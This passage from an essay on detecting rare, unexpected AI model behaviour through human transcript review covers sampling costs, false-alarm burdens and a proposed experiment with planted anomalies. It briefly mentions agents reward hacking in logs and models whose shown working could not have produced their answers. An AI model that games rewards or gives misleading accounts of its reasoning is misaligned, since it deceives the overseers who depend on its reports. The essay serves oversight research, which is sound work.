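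Readers also need hours that nobody can claim for other work, like the extra months that Betley's team had. How many hours they need depends on how rare the behavior is. If it occurs in a fraction f of transcripts, the number that someone must sample for a 95 percent chance of including at least one case is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3 / f

The table assumes five minutes per transcript.

| How often the behavior occurs | Transcripts to read | Hours of reading | Hours if readers notice it half the time |
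|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |

Any developer can afford the first row, and a large company can afford the second for an important model. Beyond that, people need software to select what they read. Very long transcripts, like those in the Hugging Face incident, would make even the first row expensive.

If only one reader in ten reports a behavior, the report should still be kept, since storing it costs almost nothing. The search for gravitational lenses on Zooniverse suggests that the amount of discussion may be a better signal than the number of votes. Checking reports takes a lot of work, but a quick attempt to reproduce the behavior would eliminate many false alarms.

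Teams could also pair newcomers with experts. This worked well for Jocelyn Bell and Hewish, but nobody has measured its benefit in AI testing. The experts would lose some time to questions with obvious answers, and the newcomers would need permission to see confidential material.

Finally, outside reports need a specific person to read them, so that they don't wait about four months, as Hanny van Arkel's question did. Petri's developers accept new seeds through GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but that suits people who know how to write a test. Someone who has only seen a chatbot do something strange needs a simpler form. It should ask for the full prompts, the model version and the number of attempts, including those in which nothing strange happened. The main cost is the salary of the person who reads the forms.

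### The case for relying on professionals

A company's staff can test a model before its release, while outsiders usually have to wait until the public is using it. The staff can also study real conversations, which a company can't hand to thousands of volunteers without violating its users' privacy. A delay of four months is harmless when the discovery is a cloud of gas, but it could be serious when the discovery is a dangerous behavior.

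Following up can also take more resources than any volunteer has. During its investigation, METR repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise the limit on how much text it could process, from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR is an outside organization, but it had professional staff, a large budget and OpenAI's cooperation.

The most serious objection to inviting more reports is the number of false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI models caught about 98 percent of the reward hacking in agents' logs, but only 40 percent of their alarms were correct.

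Those figures were for a known problem, and the proportion of false alarms would be much higher for a rare one. If they came from 100,000 logs, about 98,000 of the logs were harmless, and 3,000 false alarms is a rate of about 3 percent. If a new kind of fault occurred in only ten logs, the same rate would produce about 3,000 false alarms for ten catches. Checking them at 15 minutes each would take 750 hours, or 75 hours per catch. The proportion could be even higher for an inbox open to a billion users.

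These are good reasons to have professionals do the follow-up and test unreleased models, but weaker reasons to rely only on professionals to notice unexpected behavior, since outsiders can look at any public model. Most of the changes above don't require volunteers. A company can ask its own staff an open question and give them a week to read transcripts, without showing any to outsiders.

### An experiment with planted and natural anomalies

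Most of the evidence for these measures comes from astronomy and laboratory tasks. An experiment could test whether it also applies to AI transcripts. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a useful precedent. METR randomly assigned people to one of two AI models and gave everyone the same programming task and eight hours of active time, so it could compare what they achieved with each model.

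The new experiment would need 240 people, half of them professional AI evaluators and half people from other occupations. Researchers can't assign a background at random, but within each half they could randomly assign one of three instructions:

- a checklist of ten known risks
- the same checklist, plus a sentence asking for anything else that seems strange
- only the question "What is interesting or strange here?"

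Everyone would first read ten ordinary transcripts, so that even the newcomers had some idea of what is normal. They would then have eight hours to read 96 transcripts, at five minutes each. Everyone would get the same 92 conversations that nobody had examined before. The other four transcripts would contain planted anomalies, drawn at random from a set of 24 so that the result did not depend too much on which few anomalies were chosen.

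The researchers could plant anomalies by giving the model hidden instructions, as Rosu and Wang did. Some anomalies should be obvious to anyone, such as the model repeatedly mentioning a brother the user doesn't have. Others should require preparation to notice, such as the model getting every sum right but showing steps that could not have led to the answer.

Each instruction would go to 80 people, who together would have 320 chances to find a planted anomaly. If the chance of finding one rose from 10 percent with the checklist to 20 percent with the open question, the experiment would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. This allows for a correlation of 0.2 between one person's results on different anomalies, since some people are more alert than others. At $50 an hour, the reading would cost $96,000, about a quarter of what METR spent on AI models for its investigation.

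The natural anomalies matter more, because nobody invented them. A panel would check every report without knowing who made it or what instruction that person had received. It would count a report as a find if the behavior was real, new and not a fault in the setup. The comparison between groups would be fair even though nobody would know how many natural anomalies the transcripts contained, because every group would read the same transcripts.

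The overlap between groups would even give a rough estimate of what everyone missed. If the evaluators find a anomalies, the others find b, and m are on both lists, the estimated total is

N = a × b / m

If one group finds six anomalies, the other finds four, and two of these are the same, the estimated total, N, is 12. Together the groups would have found eight, leaving four undiscovered. The estimate is probably too low, because anomalies that are easy for one group to find tend to be easy for the other.

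Researchers should count the time spent on false alarms as part of the cost of each find. If a group spends T hours reading and submits R reports, each of which takes c hours to check, and F of them are real finds, then

hours per find = (T + cR) / F

Here are some invented results for the average person in two of the groups.

| | Open question | Checklist only |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of reading | 8 | 8 |
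| Real finds | 1 | 0.5 |
| False alarms | 12 | 2 |
| Hours per find, with 15-minute checks | 11 | 17 |
| Hours per find, with two-hour checks | 34 | 26 |

Asking the open question turns up twice as much as the checklist in both cases, but it is more efficient only if a check takes less than an hour. A developer who can reproduce a behavior quickly should therefore prefer the open question, while one who can't might do better with the checklist.

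At the end, the researchers would show people the planted anomalies they had not reported and ask whether they had noticed them. The answers would help show whether people miss things or just don't mention them, which the Tyran experiment left open. If many people given only the checklist had noticed the anomalies, and people given the extra sentence reported them, adding that sentence would fix most of the problem. If the evaluators did better than the newcomers under every instruction, a company would gain more by changing its instructions than by recruiting volunteers.

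Researchers could also give the same transcripts and instructions to several AI models, at little extra cost, to test whether models can be the prepared observers. Eight hours is too short to test whether participants follow up on what they notice, and paid participants may not behave like volunteers who chose the work. In a second stage, researchers could offer two paid weeks of investigation to a random half of the people with confirmed finds, then compare how many in each half produced an explanation.
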